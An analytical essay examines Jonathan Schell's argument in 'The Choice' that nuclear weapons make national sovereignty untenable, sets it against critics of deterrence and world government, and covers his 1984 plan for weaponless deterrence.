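# Jonathan Schell's "The Choice": national sovereignty and the abolition of nuclear arms

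## Why Schell thought nuclear weapons had made sovereign states untenable

"The Choice" is the last of three essays in Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war. Schell (1943–2014) was an American staff writer at *The New Yorker*, which printed the essays in February 1982. Knopf published them as a book that April. At the time, campaigners were calling for a nuclear freeze, an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. Officials in the Reagan administration had alarmed people by talking about nuclear war as something a country might win. Public concern showed in publishing, and Time counted about 250 books on nuclear weapons in 1982, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier. In *Avoiding Nuclear War*, a hostile essay for Partisan Review, the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) wrote that Schell's book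 became "almost instantly a scriptural text" for the peace movement.

In the first two essays, Schell concludes that a full-scale war, fought with the fifty thousand or so warheads then in existence, might kill every human being and so prevent all future generations. Nobody could prove that it would, but because the loss would be total and final, he holds that people must treat the possibility, morally and politically, as if it were a certainty (p. 219). In "The Choice", he asks which features of the world's political arrangements sustain the danger.

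### Sovereignty and the decision by arms

Schell starts by defining a sovereign state as one with the right and the power to go to war to defend or pursue its interests (p. 187). He calls the link between sovereignty and war "almost a definitional one", but he also argues on practical grounds that a state that could not fight could not stay independent of armed neighbours. The system of sovereignty is his term for a world divided into such states, with war as the last resort for settling their disputes. Nobody designed this system, which already existed when recorded history began.

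The definition is odd because sovereignty usually means supreme authority within a territory, including the power to make laws, raise taxes and run courts, and states have renounced war without losing any of that. The historian Theodore Draper, who attacked Schell's book in The New York Review of Books of July 15, 1982, mentions the 1928 pact in which sixty-two nations outlawed war. Nobody thought the signatories had stopped being sovereign. Schell could easily reply that they gave up the right to wage war only on paper and kept their armies. Draper himself says they signed the pact, celebrated it and forgot it.

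Japan and Costa Rica are harder for Schell to explain. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war "as a sovereign right of the nation", and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, yet both went on governing themselves. Schell could answer that both still rely on other countries' power to make war, since American forces protect Japan and a treaty commits other states in the Americas to come to Costa Rica's aid. That is probably right, but it changes the claim. A single state can evidently do without war and remain sovereign in the ordinary sense, but it may be impossible for a whole world of independent states to do without war and put nothing in its place. The rest of the argument needs only this weaker claim. It also follows that a country "giving up sovereignty", in Schell's sense, would lose its armed forces and its right to fight, but not obviously its parliament.

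Schell takes his account of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that everything in war rests on "the decision by arms". That decision comes when one side's strength gives out, or when both sides can see that it is about to, and the loser makes terms. Clausewitz compared it to the cash payment behind dealings on credit, which may seldom take place but on which the whole business depends. Schell infers that war always depended on weakness (p. 190). One side had to collapse while the other was still standing, and this could happen only because people's means of destruction were limited. Large nuclear arsenals remove that limit. Neither side's forces run out before both countries have ceased to exist, and the missiles may go on flying after that. Schell refuses to call this war, because no one could achieve anything by it.

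He then extends the point to conventional war between nuclear powers (pp. 191–192). The losing side would have to accept defeat while holding weapons that could reverse it, and he doubts that any government would do so. His evidence is NATO policy. Western governments believed that the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces in Europe, and the United States openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons there rather than lose. He adds that no two nuclear powers had fought each other in thirty-six years, even with conventional arms.

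Nuclear powers have sometimes fought each other with conventional weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969, when both countries had the bomb. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir, and Pakistan pulled its troops back without using one. So a nuclear power can accept a conventional defeat, at least a small one far from its capital. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons keep the peace, allowed for such cases. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that in a nuclear world "only limited wars can be fought". Schell's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that no nuclear power can expect to conquer another, or to take from it something it regards as vital, by conventional means.

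Schell argues that nuclear weapons had ended war between the great powers and that nothing had replaced it. States still had clashing interests but had lost their final means of deciding who gave way, which is why he thinks the trouble lies deeper than the weapons. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* summed up the essays as an argument that nuclear weapons had made war obsolete. Schell rejects that word because a tool becomes obsolete when a better one replaces it, as the car replaced the horse (pp. 192–193).

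### The second strike

Governments filled the gap with nuclear deterrence, in which each threatened to destroy any attacker in return. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described it as the certainty of suicide for the aggressor. The policy requires that enough of a country's weapons survive the worst first strike an enemy can launch, and that the enemy's population be exposed to retaliation. Strangely, this makes bomb shelters dangerous, because the side that has them may be tempted to attack. Each side also has an interest in the safety of the other's missiles, since a government that fears losing its missiles in a crisis may fire them first. Schell gives the doctrine credit for its acknowledgment that nobody can win (p. 199), and he prefers its adherents to the strategists who still hoped for victory.

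Schell's objection to deterrence concerns what happens after a first strike. In earlier times, deterrence was a by-product of being able to win. If the threat failed, the defender fought for victory, and so always had a reason to carry the threat out. A nuclear power whose cities are gone has nothing left to win. Schell pictures its leaders in bunkers, or in aircraft with nowhere to land, still in command of submarines and silos but with no country to defend (pp. 203–204). Retaliation would save none of their people and might kill everyone else. The second strike was meant only to prevent the first, so it has no purpose once the first has happened (p. 202). Schell calls it "an open question" whether the leaders would retaliate anyway.

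Strategists knew that threats of nuclear retaliation were hard to believe, and Schell uses their remedies as evidence of how serious the problem is (pp. 204–206). Herman Kahn suggested that a government should appear irrationally committed to retaliation, and decided that pretending would not be enough and that one must "really intend to do it". The economist Thomas Schelling proposed leaving part of the decision to chance. He pictured the brink of war as a slope on which either side might slip and drag the other down, not as the cliff edge most people had imagined, where each could stop and think. Kahn also described, without recommending it, a doomsday machine that would blow up the world automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. In 1960 he thought one might cost as little as ten billion dollars. Such a machine would solve the problem completely, because no one could doubt the retaliation.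 But hardly anyone, including Kahn, would want it built, because people do not want doom under any circumstances, and Schell treats this as a reason to reject the logic that leads to it.

### What the weapons are for

If governments held nuclear weapons only to stop other governments from using theirs, they could achieve the same end by all disarming together. Schell thinks they do not disarm because they also hold the weapons to protect national interests, as they once held armies, though their leaders mention this aim less often (pp. 209–210). Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". Schell adds that safety lasts only as long as nations respect one another's vital interests, and "otherwise, we end the world".

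Schell's example is the Persian Gulf (pp. 211–214). In December 1979 the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan, oversaw the killing of its president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed its own man. President Carter cut grain sales, asked American athletes to stay away from the Moscow Olympics and put off ratification of an arms treaty, but he threatened no force, because Afghanistan was not a vital American interest. The oil of Iran and Saudi Arabia was vital, however, and in his State of the Union address the next month Carter said that the United States would repel any outside attempt to control the Gulf "by any means necessary, including military force". Soon afterwards a newspaper reported a Defense Department study which found that the United States should consider using nuclear weapons if Soviet troops invaded northern Iran. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional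 forces in the region and could answer a nuclear attack in kind. Schell concludes that Carter was in effect threatening a general nuclear war over oil.

The case shows a choice no earlier statesman had faced. A leader who believes another nuclear power is moving against a vital interest can either let it happen or threaten an action that could never make sense to carry out. A government that let it happen every time would end up at its rival's mercy.

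Draper calls this reading of Carter's words "the wildest and most irresponsible exaggeration", since "any means necessary" left the president free to do almost anything. He is right about Carter's wording, but he does not mention the Defense Department study or the balance of forces, which Schell bases his reading on. Even so, a study that recommends considering nuclear weapons is less than a threat to use them, and Schell only supposes that the administration leaked it on purpose. It would be fair to say that Carter visibly left the nuclear option open and hoped Moscow would notice.

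Draper's view of what the weapons are for supports Schell's argument. The primary mission of NATO's nuclear deterrent, he writes, is to prevent a *conventional* war in Europe. In a reply to readers in The New York Review of Books of September 23, 1982, he defends the alliance's refusal to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, because such a promise would let Soviet leaders calculate their risk and perhaps attack. This policy uses a nuclear threat to defend territory, which Schell says statesmen prefer not to admit. Schell goes too far only when he adds that without such aims governments could quickly dismantle the weapons (p. 217), since even a country with no ambitions might keep a few bombs for fear that a rival had hidden some.

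Schell illustrates the whole system by asking the reader to imagine a group of people in a room around a single bomb, large enough to kill them all (pp. 215–216). Each person holds a switch that can set it off and owns valuables that some of the others want and think they have a right to. Now and then a new person comes in with another switch. They assure one another that the arrangement exists to frighten everybody into keeping still, and that using a switch would be insane. Yet whenever they quarrel over who owns what, they swear to set off the bomb if they do not get their way. A few suspect that whoever acts first may survive.

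Schell connects his image of a room with one bomb to an old distinction in political philosophy. In a state of nature, people live under no authority, and each keeps his own capacity for violence. In a civil state, they hand that capacity to a common authority, which uses it under law. The nuclear powers have done half of this. Their arsenals amount to a single force that will punish everyone if anyone breaks the rules, but no authority controls it, and each power can destroy the rest. Schell thinks this is worse than plain anarchy, in which the harm one person can do has some limit. The image is persuasive partly because the bomb either kills everyone or doesn't go off. Real arsenals also allow for a single warhead, a strike on missile silos, or a war that stops. Anyone who thinks those outcomes likely will find the image misleading.

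### The argument set out

Put as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Independent states need some final way of settling their disputes, and that way has been war.
2. War settles a dispute only if one side's strength gives out before both sides are destroyed.
3. Between nuclear powers this can no longer happen, whether they begin with nuclear or with conventional arms.
4. Nuclear powers therefore protect their interests by threatening a retaliation that would serve no purpose if they ever had to carry it out.
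5. Sooner or later, by decision or by accident, that arrangement will fail.
6. The failure might end the human species, and no national interest could justify the risk.

From these Schell concludes that people must give up both the weapons and the system of sovereignty that keeps them in place.

Schell's argument depends mostly on two of its premises. The first is that independent states cannot do without war or a substitute for it. If they can, abolishing nuclear weapons might be enough, and by 1984 Schell himself was proposing to do that while keeping sovereign states. The second is that deterrence must eventually fail. He gives no estimate of the risk, but says flatly that a holocaust "not only might occur but will occur" unless the world gets rid of its nuclear arsenals (p. 183), and refers to "the inevitable human or mechanical mistake" (p. 217).

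Schell's view that failure is inevitable assumes that the yearly risk of nuclear war will not fall fast enough. If the risk is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero after that. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every ten years, the chance of never having a nuclear war settles at about 82 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Schell and his best critics disagree about whether the risk can fall while states keep the bomb.

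### The case for keeping deterrence

Draper argues that Schell can dismiss the second strike only by assuming a perfect first one. An attack that destroyed every weapon would need total surprise, and preparations on that scale would probably alert the victim, who might then fire first. The American arsenal was spread over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. No enemy could count on destroying all the submarines at once, so an attacker had to allow for retaliation. Even if retaliation would be irrational, as Schell thinks, an attacker cannot be sure that it will not come, and that doubt deters. Draper adds that if the only choices left are peace and annihilation, as Schell says, then both sides have every reason to choose peace, and deterrence has come back in "through the back door".

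Dennis Wrong asks why any government would aim at total destruction. The sensible targets for a first strike are the silos and bombers that could hit back, he argues, and leaders who burned the cities while leaving the submarines alone "would have to be crazy". Wrong also believes that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war with conventional arms, which would otherwise almost certainly have broken out and killed far more people than the first two. The cause of the long peace after 1945 is hard to establish, since nobody can rerun those decades without the bomb, but Schell too attributes the "jittery peace" between the superpowers to their having lost the option of war (p. 193).

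Both critics want fewer weapons. Draper favours minimum deterrence, in which a country keeps only enough weapons to make retaliation certain and intolerable. He quotes two American experts, Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky, who estimated that a few thousand of the world's fifty thousand warheads could kill most of the city dwellers of both superpowers. President Carter said in 1979 that a single Poseidon submarine, with less than 2 per cent of the American nuclear force, could destroy every large and medium-sized city in the Soviet Union. Draper argues that any weapons beyond the minimum are redundant, and that a government could stop at that level without waiting for a treaty.

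The journalist Thomas Powers, whose letter The New York Review of Books printed in September, thought this too easy. A threat to destroy a whole country deters little except an attack on the same scale, because nobody believes a government would carry it out over anything smaller. Minimum deterrence would therefore need deep cuts on both sides and less threatening weapons, which would require the negotiations that Draper had dismissed. This objection is especially awkward for Draper because he also wants the bomb to deter a Soviet tank attack on West Germany.

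Schell had conceded more than his critics allowed. On pages 207 and 208 he lists three things that deter attack in practice, despite the gaps in deterrence theory. First, an attacker cannot rule out that leaders whose country has just been wiped out might retaliate for revenge. Second, no one can predict what will happen after the first nuclear weapon goes off, so governments have to assume the worst. Schell cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides took care not to start a war of any kind. Third, he believes the leaders of both superpowers shrink from using nuclear weapons. Draper quotes this last admission with a weary "at last" and answers that too many of the century's leaders had not been averse to the unspeakable. Draper does not mention that Schell had already made Draper's own argument about the attacker's doubt on the previous page.

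The two men agree that deterrence works most of the time but differ over how long anyone may rely on it. Schell's position is stronger, because none of his three deterrents is certain to work. The threat of revenge makes an attacker hesitate, but if he attacks anyway, revenge completes the catastrophe. Revulsion depends on who is in office. None of the three can stop a faulty computer chip from causing the catastrophe, a possibility Schell mentions (p. 182), and a smaller arsenal can malfunction too.

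Fewer weapons might still weaken Schell's case against sovereignty in a way he does not consider in "The Choice". Early in the book he distinguishes the destruction of the warring nations from the extinction of mankind, and remarks that the right political response to each would presumably differ (p. 6). His case against sovereignty rests on extinction. If both superpowers cut their forces to a few hundred warheads, a war between them would be far less likely to end the species, and Schell would lose his strongest reason for remaking the world's politics. He would still have good reasons left, because a state with one submarine's worth of warheads can kill most of the people in another country's cities, and it would go on threatening to do so whenever it thought a vital interest was at stake.

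## Schell's remedy, and the charge that it was utopian and vague

Schell asks for disarmament and for a nonviolent way of making the decisions that states used to reach through war. On page 220 the disarmament covers only nuclear weapons, but by page 227 it has become "global disarmament, both nuclear and conventional". He means the broader version, since he argues for it in the pages between.

### The two aims

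Schell thinks neither disarmament nor an agreed way of settling disputes can succeed alone (p. 221). If states disarmed without another way to settle their disputes, every new clash would tempt them to rearm. If they agreed on a way to settle disputes but kept their weapons, a government that disliked a decision could fight it, so no decision would be binding.

Schell would also abolish conventional weapons, for similar reasons (pp. 225–226). A state that defends itself with arms of any kind is still sovereign in his sense, and so free to build a nuclear bomb. A state losing a conventional war would also be tempted to build a bomb that could save it. And the nuclear powers will not give up their armies while other countries keep theirs, so every country has to disarm.

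The philosopher Jeff McMahan, then a research student at Cambridge, called this argument important but not decisive. In *The End of the Future*, his review for the London Review of Books of 1 July 1982, he suggested that a country with strong enough non-nuclear defences might have no reason to turn to the bomb, even in wartime. He took the idea from the essay collection *Disarming Europe*. One contributor, Anders Boserup, wanted forces that could defend a country but plainly could not invade another, with no long-range weapons or long-distance transport. Guided missiles had become light enough for one soldier to carry, which favoured defenders, since attackers depend more on tanks. Local militias might use them in the forests and villages along West Germany's border.

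McMahan also reverses Schell's order, arguing that people will not agree to ban the bomb until they believe something else can defend them. That seems right, at least about public opinion. Putting the alternative defence first doesn't remove Schell's worst case, because a country whose militias are losing still has the motive and the knowledge to build a bomb. But a country in Schell's disarmed world would have both too if it saw its neighbour raising an army.

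### Knowledge is the deterrent

No treaty can abolish the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, and Schell tries to put that knowledge to use (pp. 221–223). Under the existing system, governments use the fear of nuclear war both to prevent it and to protect their national interests. If they destroyed the weapons, the fear would remain, but it would serve only to prevent nuclear war. Everyone would be afraid to rearm because they would know that it might lead to extinction.

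Schell's principle is therefore that "Knowledge is the deterrent" (p. 223), with no country threatening any other. He means scientific knowledge, which mankind can never lose, and also a felt understanding of what extinction would mean, above all for the people it would prevent from being born.

Schell thinks realists and idealists should both accept that all nations must give up violence together (pp. 224–225). Realists, who believe that fear governs politics, should see that no nation can now defend itself any other way. Idealists who follow Gandhi's "law of love" wanted this already. Schell thinks love fits the problem better than fear in one respect, because people's fear for themselves does nothing to protect the unborn.

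This argument has a gap. Extinction threatens everybody, but a government thinking of cheating will consider what is likely to happen to itself. If it secretly built ten bombs in a disarmed world, it would not be risking extinction, at least not soon. It would be the only nuclear power, nobody could immediately retaliate in kind, and it might expect its neighbours to give in. Schell had attacked deterrence for relying on a threat that nobody would have a reason to carry out, but his own remedy has a similar weakness, because it relies on the fear of extinction to restrain a government that has little reason to feel it.

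### First steps

Schell wants people to start at once, and says the first act could be as simple as a phone call to a friend or a local meeting (p. 227). If a bus is speeding down a mountain towards a cliff, he writes, the passengers don't hold a seminar on their predicament; they make the driver brake. For Schell, braking means a freeze on further nuclear weapons, joined by countries with and without them. He thinks it would be better still to halve the superpowers' arsenals, as George Kennan, a former American ambassador to Moscow, had recently suggested. He also wants the nuclear powers to hold talks on how to avoid blundering into a war, and to make arrangements to reduce mechanical mistakes and misjudgments in a crisis (p. 228).

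Schell does not want disarmament talks to silence anyone. He says the United States could stop shipping wheat to the Soviet Union over the repression in Poland, but should not break off the talks, because a nuclear holocaust would kill the Poles too.

Ordinary people would have to insist on all this, and Schell imagines them forming a nonviolent movement across national borders (pp. 228–230). It would be open to everyone and keep to the rules of decent political life, because once people break rules in the name of survival, no rule is safe. It would treat no one as an enemy, not even the leaders who control the weapons. The Soviet government had silenced its own people, so citizens of free countries would have to put pressure on every government as best they could.

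These steps are clear enough, but a freeze or a fifty per cent cut would leave sovereignty untouched, and the cut would still leave twenty-five thousand of the fifty thousand warheads. The essay does not explain why governments that had agreed to such a cut would go on to give up their armies.

### The missing institutions

Schell says he has "not sought to define a political solution" (p. 219) and leaves both the political theory and the practical steps to others. Reviewers nevertheless named world government as his solution. Time reported that he thought it imperative, and Wrong wrote that he proposed to institute it. A retrospective in The New Republic, published around 2020, used the phrase "world government" again.

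The words "world government" never occur in "The Choice", and the book's index has no entry for them. Schell writes of "global political arrangements" to arbitrate disputes (p. 194), and complains that the nuclear powers have pooled their means of violence without a central authority to preside over them (p. 216). He says that we must "found a political system for the peaceful settlement of international disputes" (p. 226). The reviewers' reading is natural, because the central authority in the civil state he uses as his comparison has both laws and the force to uphold them. But his words would also fit a world court or an assembly that votes on disputes, either of which would take far less power from governments than a world state would.

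In "The Choice", Schell asks readers to prefer his remedy to deterrence, but he describes only deterrence, so they can hardly compare the dangers of the two. For most of the book, it is a sufficient defence that a writer can describe the nuclear danger without knowing how to end it, but that defence is weaker when he is recommending a remedy.

Wrong asks how an international authority would stop local groups from secretly rearming, since ethnic and ideological quarrels would presumably continue after the states were gone. Schell dismisses the problem too quickly, saying only that once a political solution exists, disarmament becomes "a merely technical matter" (p. 225). Inspectors who found 99.9 per cent of fifty thousand warheads would still have missed fifty. A good political settlement would give governments less reason to hide any, which is probably what Schell had in mind, but a single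 government that hid some anyway could undo the arrangement.

### Is permanent deterrence more realistic?

In The New York Review of Books, Draper placed *The Fate of the Earth* in a genre of "political fantasy and millennial daydreaming". Wrong thought that useful proposals should deal with the level of deterrence, and that the alternative was to fantasise about lions and tigers lying down with lambs. Michael Mandelbaum, whose history of nuclear strategy Schell had drawn on, was closer to Schell on what a solution would require. In a discussion that The Harvard Crimson printed in June 1982, he said that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as a problem seems to need a more radical change in world politics than people had reason to expect in their lifetimes. His example was the disappearance of sovereignty.

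Schell expected the charge. He replies that keeping the weapons for ever and hoping that nobody uses them is not realistic, and he calls this sort of realism "biological nihilism" (p. 218). He says that people chose to live in a system of sovereign states and can choose another. He admits that the change would be frightening and even "truly perilous" (p. 219).

Some hawks later came to share part of his view. In January 1985 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's former national security adviser, and two co-authors defended the Reagan administration's plan for missile defences in space. They wrote that people should encourage the aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* pointed out that people who shared their opinions had fiercely attacked Schell in 1982 for making the same point.

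How unrealistic permanent deterrence is depends on whether the yearly risk of nuclear war keeps falling. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade has a ceiling, because the first ten years add roughly ten percentage points, the next ten about five, then two and a half, and a series like that cannot pass twenty. (The true limit is a little lower because the world can have its first nuclear war only once.)

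Wrong complained that Schell treats a possible catastrophe as a likely one. The complaint is fair, because the risk might fall.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked nuclear experts how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. In its 2024 report, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert put the chance at 5 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 1 per cent. Spread evenly, the experts' figure is about a quarter of 1 per cent a year, which would come to about 22 per cent over a century.

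The absence of nuclear war since 1982 also counts against Schell's most urgent language. He wrote that the holocaust would come "if not this year, then the next" (p. 184). If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the world would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 64 per cent, so the absence of war is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

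I think most readers would agree with Schell that it is bad to accept forever a one-in-five chance of such a war each century.

That does not make Schell's remedy achievable, since his remedy and reliance on the status quo could both be unrealistic. The New Republic judged his programme "no less realistic" than the belief that the status quo can last, and the arithmetic supports no stronger claim.

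### Who would have to give up power

Brian Martin, a peace activist in the mathematics department of the Australian National University, thought Schell had no idea how to abolish national sovereignty. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, agrees that sovereignty is a key to the nuclear threat. But he objects to the word "we" in Schell's claim that the self-extinction of the species is something "we plan in certain circumstances to commit" (p. 186). Martin answers that particular elites run the states and the armed forces and owe their privileges to them. He argues that these elites are therefore the least likely to dismantle either, and that telling them about the danger will not be enough.

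The closest Schell comes to a reply is his claim that leaders in the democracies threaten the world "only with our permission, and even at our bidding" (p. 230). This is partly right, since voters have often rewarded politicians who promised more weapons. But it offers no way to deal with a government that ignores its public, and Schell admits that he doesn't know what people in the Soviet Union wanted.

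Martin proposes what he calls social defence, in which a population resists an invader, or its own government, by strikes, boycotts, refusals to obey and parallel institutions. This would give a country without an army a way to resist, which Schell's plan lacks. It is also slow, since Martin expects grassroots change to take decades or even centuries. He thinks that talk of imminent extinction drives people back to pleading with their leaders, because there seems to be no time for anything else. If the yearly risk is high, though, there may in fact be too little time for grassroots change.

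Martin also points out that nation-states are only a few hundred years old, whereas Schell says his system existed at the beginning of recorded history. The mistake does little damage to Schell's argument, because his definition is broad enough to include ancient cities and kingdoms that fought each other. If anything, the correction helps him, because people who have changed their form of state before can presumably do it again.

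### The danger of a world state

If Schell's remedy does require a world government, as the reviewers claimed, it faces an objection that Immanuel Kant raised in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single power ruling everyone would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that agreed to renounce war. The American philosopher John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as peoples tried to win their freedom. Wrong raised the same fear about Schell's plan, asking whether it might need a world police force of "totalitarian reach".

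Schell says very little about this. He suggests that the popular movement might one day act as a check on "whatever political institutions were invented to replace war" (p. 229), so he did expect those institutions to have power that somebody might abuse. A defender could add that an authority in a disarmed world would need few weapons because it would face no armies. But to find a hidden bomb workshop, its inspectors would need the right to enter any building, and the authority could also use that right against its critics.

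The civil war half of Rawls's prediction is the more awkward one for Schell. Early in the essay, Schell says that by "war" he means only international war, and that he will not discuss revolutionary war (p. 187). Under a world government, every war would be a civil war or a revolution, the kind he left out, and the rebels would also know how to build a nuclear bomb.

A world tyranny would have no foreign rivals to bring it down, and might last a very long time. Anyone who agrees with Schell that a possible irreversible loss should be taken as seriously as a certain one has to worry about this too. Schell could fairly answer that people sometimes overthrow tyrants but cannot recover from extinction.

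### If some people would survive

That answer depends on extinction being a real possibility, which several critics denied. Martin put the worst case at about 500 million deaths from the direct effects of the weapons, and conceivably several hundred million more if farming or the economy broke down. About 4 billion people would survive, most of them uninjured. He said Schell repeatedly took the worst interpretation of each effect and later treated it as certain. For instance, Schell assumed a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States, when the whole Soviet arsenal came to perhaps 7,500 megatons.

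Schell's argument also relied on damage to the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Very large explosions carry nitrogen oxides high enough to destroy ozone, but both superpowers had been replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones, whose explosions do not. Martin adds that people at the equator live under about half as much ozone as people at middle latitudes, and are not known to go blind more often.

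The weapons physicist Samuel Cohen made a related complaint in *Irresponsible Warnings*, a review for Reason. Schell had described the effects of twenty-megaton bombs at length, yet the Soviet Union had tested nothing that large for almost twenty years. Cohen also quoted a Soviet military journal to show that Soviet planners meant to destroy weapons and war industry rather than whole regions. This is only moderately reassuring, because leaders do not always follow their doctrine and many of those targets lay in or near cities.

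Both critics were writing just as the science changed. Martin himself mentions a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight for months. Sagan (1983) noted that some policymakers had dismissed claims of extinction, including Schell's, as alarmist. He and his colleagues argued that the smoke could cause severe worldwide cooling, or "nuclear winter". This danger, which Schell had not known about, partly replaced his weakened ozone argument.

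Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) later estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Other researchers think that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, stresses the uncertainty at every step, from how much of a city burns to how high the smoke rises. Five billion deaths would be many times Martin's worst case, but would still leave survivors.

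McMahan questions whether Schell has explained why extinction is so much worse than that. Schell says that future people matter for their own sakes and would have the chance to be glad they were born. McMahan compares two choices. In the first, mankind either dies out or continues. In the second, it continues either on Earth alone or on Earth and a second planet, which would double the number of future people. Staying on Earth alone would then deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If all that matters is how many good lives there are, the two losses are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan concludes that Schell has only partly justified the supreme importance he gives to future generations, though readers who already share his view may still accept his case against deterrence.

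Much of "The Choice" still holds if nuclear war would not cause extinction. No oilfield or border is worth five billion lives, or Martin's figure of 500 million, which he thought was reason enough to oppose preparations for nuclear war. But Schell's rule that people must treat the possibility of extinction as a certainty fails, because he bases it on a loss that is total and final. If the loss is limited, however terrible, people have to ask how much each measure would reduce the risk and what other harm it might do. Halving the arsenals looks good on that test. Abolishing sovereignty might turn out better or worse, and Schell does not describe its replacement in enough detail for anyone to tell.

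## Schell's 1984 plan to abolish the weapons and keep sovereign states

In *The Abolition* (1984), Schell answered the complaint that he had no plan. He now wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, "which the world shows virtually no interest in founding" (p. 88). States would keep their sovereignty and most of their means of defending it, and would give up only their nuclear weapons.

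### The plan

Schell begins with the stalemate between the superpowers, in which neither could change the political map by force because both had the bomb. He compares them to skilled chess players who can see how a game must end and stop without playing the last moves. The agreement he proposes would make the stalemate official. Each side would accept the world as it stood, which in 1984 included Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and the nuclear powers would then destroy all their warheads.

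Armies would remain, but the agreement would limit and balance them and arrange them for defence as far as possible. McMahan had suggested something similar in 1982. Inspectors would look for violations, and states could build defences against missiles and bombers. Leon Wieseltier credited Schell with putting disarmament before defences, though his 1985 essay for The New Republic mocked the rest of the plan. When both sides have thousands of missiles, one side's defences push the other to build more missiles, but defences might work against a state that cheated and had only ten bombs.

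Under the last and most original part of the plan, states could keep "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms" and stay at an agreed level of readiness to rebuild them. Any state that broke the agreement would know that the others would soon have bombs too. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation" (pp. 118–120). The quotations come from Christopher Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), the fullest study of the idea. Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, finds an early version of it in an American plan of 1946.

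In 1982 Schell had relied on the fear of extinction. A country that cheated without that fear would still have reason to fear a neighbour's new arsenal. The threat to rearm also makes sense to carry out, unlike the threat of a second strike, because a country that rebuilds its bombs when a rival does gets some protection.

The plan would also give people time. With missiles on alert, a mistake can destroy a country within an hour. If someone first had to build the warheads, a false alarm or a faulty computer chip could not start a nuclear war.

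### What Schell took back

| | "The Choice" (1982) | *The Abolition* (1984) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Abolished | Abolished |
| Conventional arms | Abolished | Kept, within limits |
| Sovereignty | Given up | Kept, at least for now |
| Disputes between states | Settled by a new political system | Frozen |
| What restrains a cheat | Fear of extinction | Rivals' ability to rebuild |

Schell's largest reversal was to drop the claim that nuclear disarmament requires conventional disarmament. He also no longer held that states must find a new way to settle their disputes before or while they disarm, and left that for later. Deterrence, which he had attacked at length, became the means of enforcing the agreement.

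Wieseltier wrote that Schell owed his readers an apology for telling them that the world needed a world government and then denying it. "The Choice" never said so in those words, but the complaint is fair about sovereignty. Schell's stated reason for the change is that governments won't give up their sovereignty. That is a good reason to look for another plan, but it does not show that his earlier argument was wrong. He had said that a country losing a conventional war would be tempted to build a bomb, and his 1984 plan would let that country keep both its army and a factory that could make the bomb.

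Some of the disappointment came from Schell's own side. In *The Abolition*, a review for the Peace Calendar, McFarlane (1984) objected that the plan kept deterrence, and doubted that fear of shame before the world would stop a superpower from cheating. McFarlane was probably right about shame, but Schell relied mainly on the factories to deter cheating.

### A state that cheats

Suppose that country A hides enough plutonium for twenty bombs before abolition. Ten years later it announces that it has built them, demands a province from country B, and gives B ten days to answer. B needs thirty days to make its first bomb. John Clarke, a reader who defended Schell in The New York Review of Books of October 25, 1984, said Schell hoped experts could guarantee "about a month".

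During its month-long monopoly, A may frighten B into handing over the province, but B and its allies will then rearm and demand it back, and A will face several hostile nuclear powers where it had faced none. If A can foresee this, it has little reason to cheat. Schell still thought so in 2007, when he wrote that "at best, the cheater would enjoy a monopoly for a brief period". The classicist Victor Davis Hanson quotes this in *The Old Schell Game* and invites the reader to imagine Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then president of Iran, with a monopoly of fifteen minutes. A ruler could destroy a city in that time, but today's arsenals might not deter a ruler willing to do that knowing what must follow, either.

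Blackmail is the more serious worry, but some historical evidence supports Schell. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not use them to get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or to stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948.

A does better if it can keep B from rearming. Suppose B has eight plants that could make bombs. Inspectors have to know where the plants are, so A knows too. A can aim two bombs at each plant and still have four left to threaten B's cities. The scheme is weakest here, because the openness that lets each country trust the others also gives a cheat a list of targets. B could hide some of its plants, but then it would appear to be cheating too.

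Defences would help B. If B can stop half of the incoming bombs, each plant has a one in four chance of surviving both attacks. The chance that A destroys all eight is then 0.75 to the power of eight, or about 10 per cent. Other countries with plants of their own would make A's position worse, since twenty bombs are too few to hit them all. But A might have defences too, and Ford points out that these would protect it against any weapons its victims managed to rebuild.

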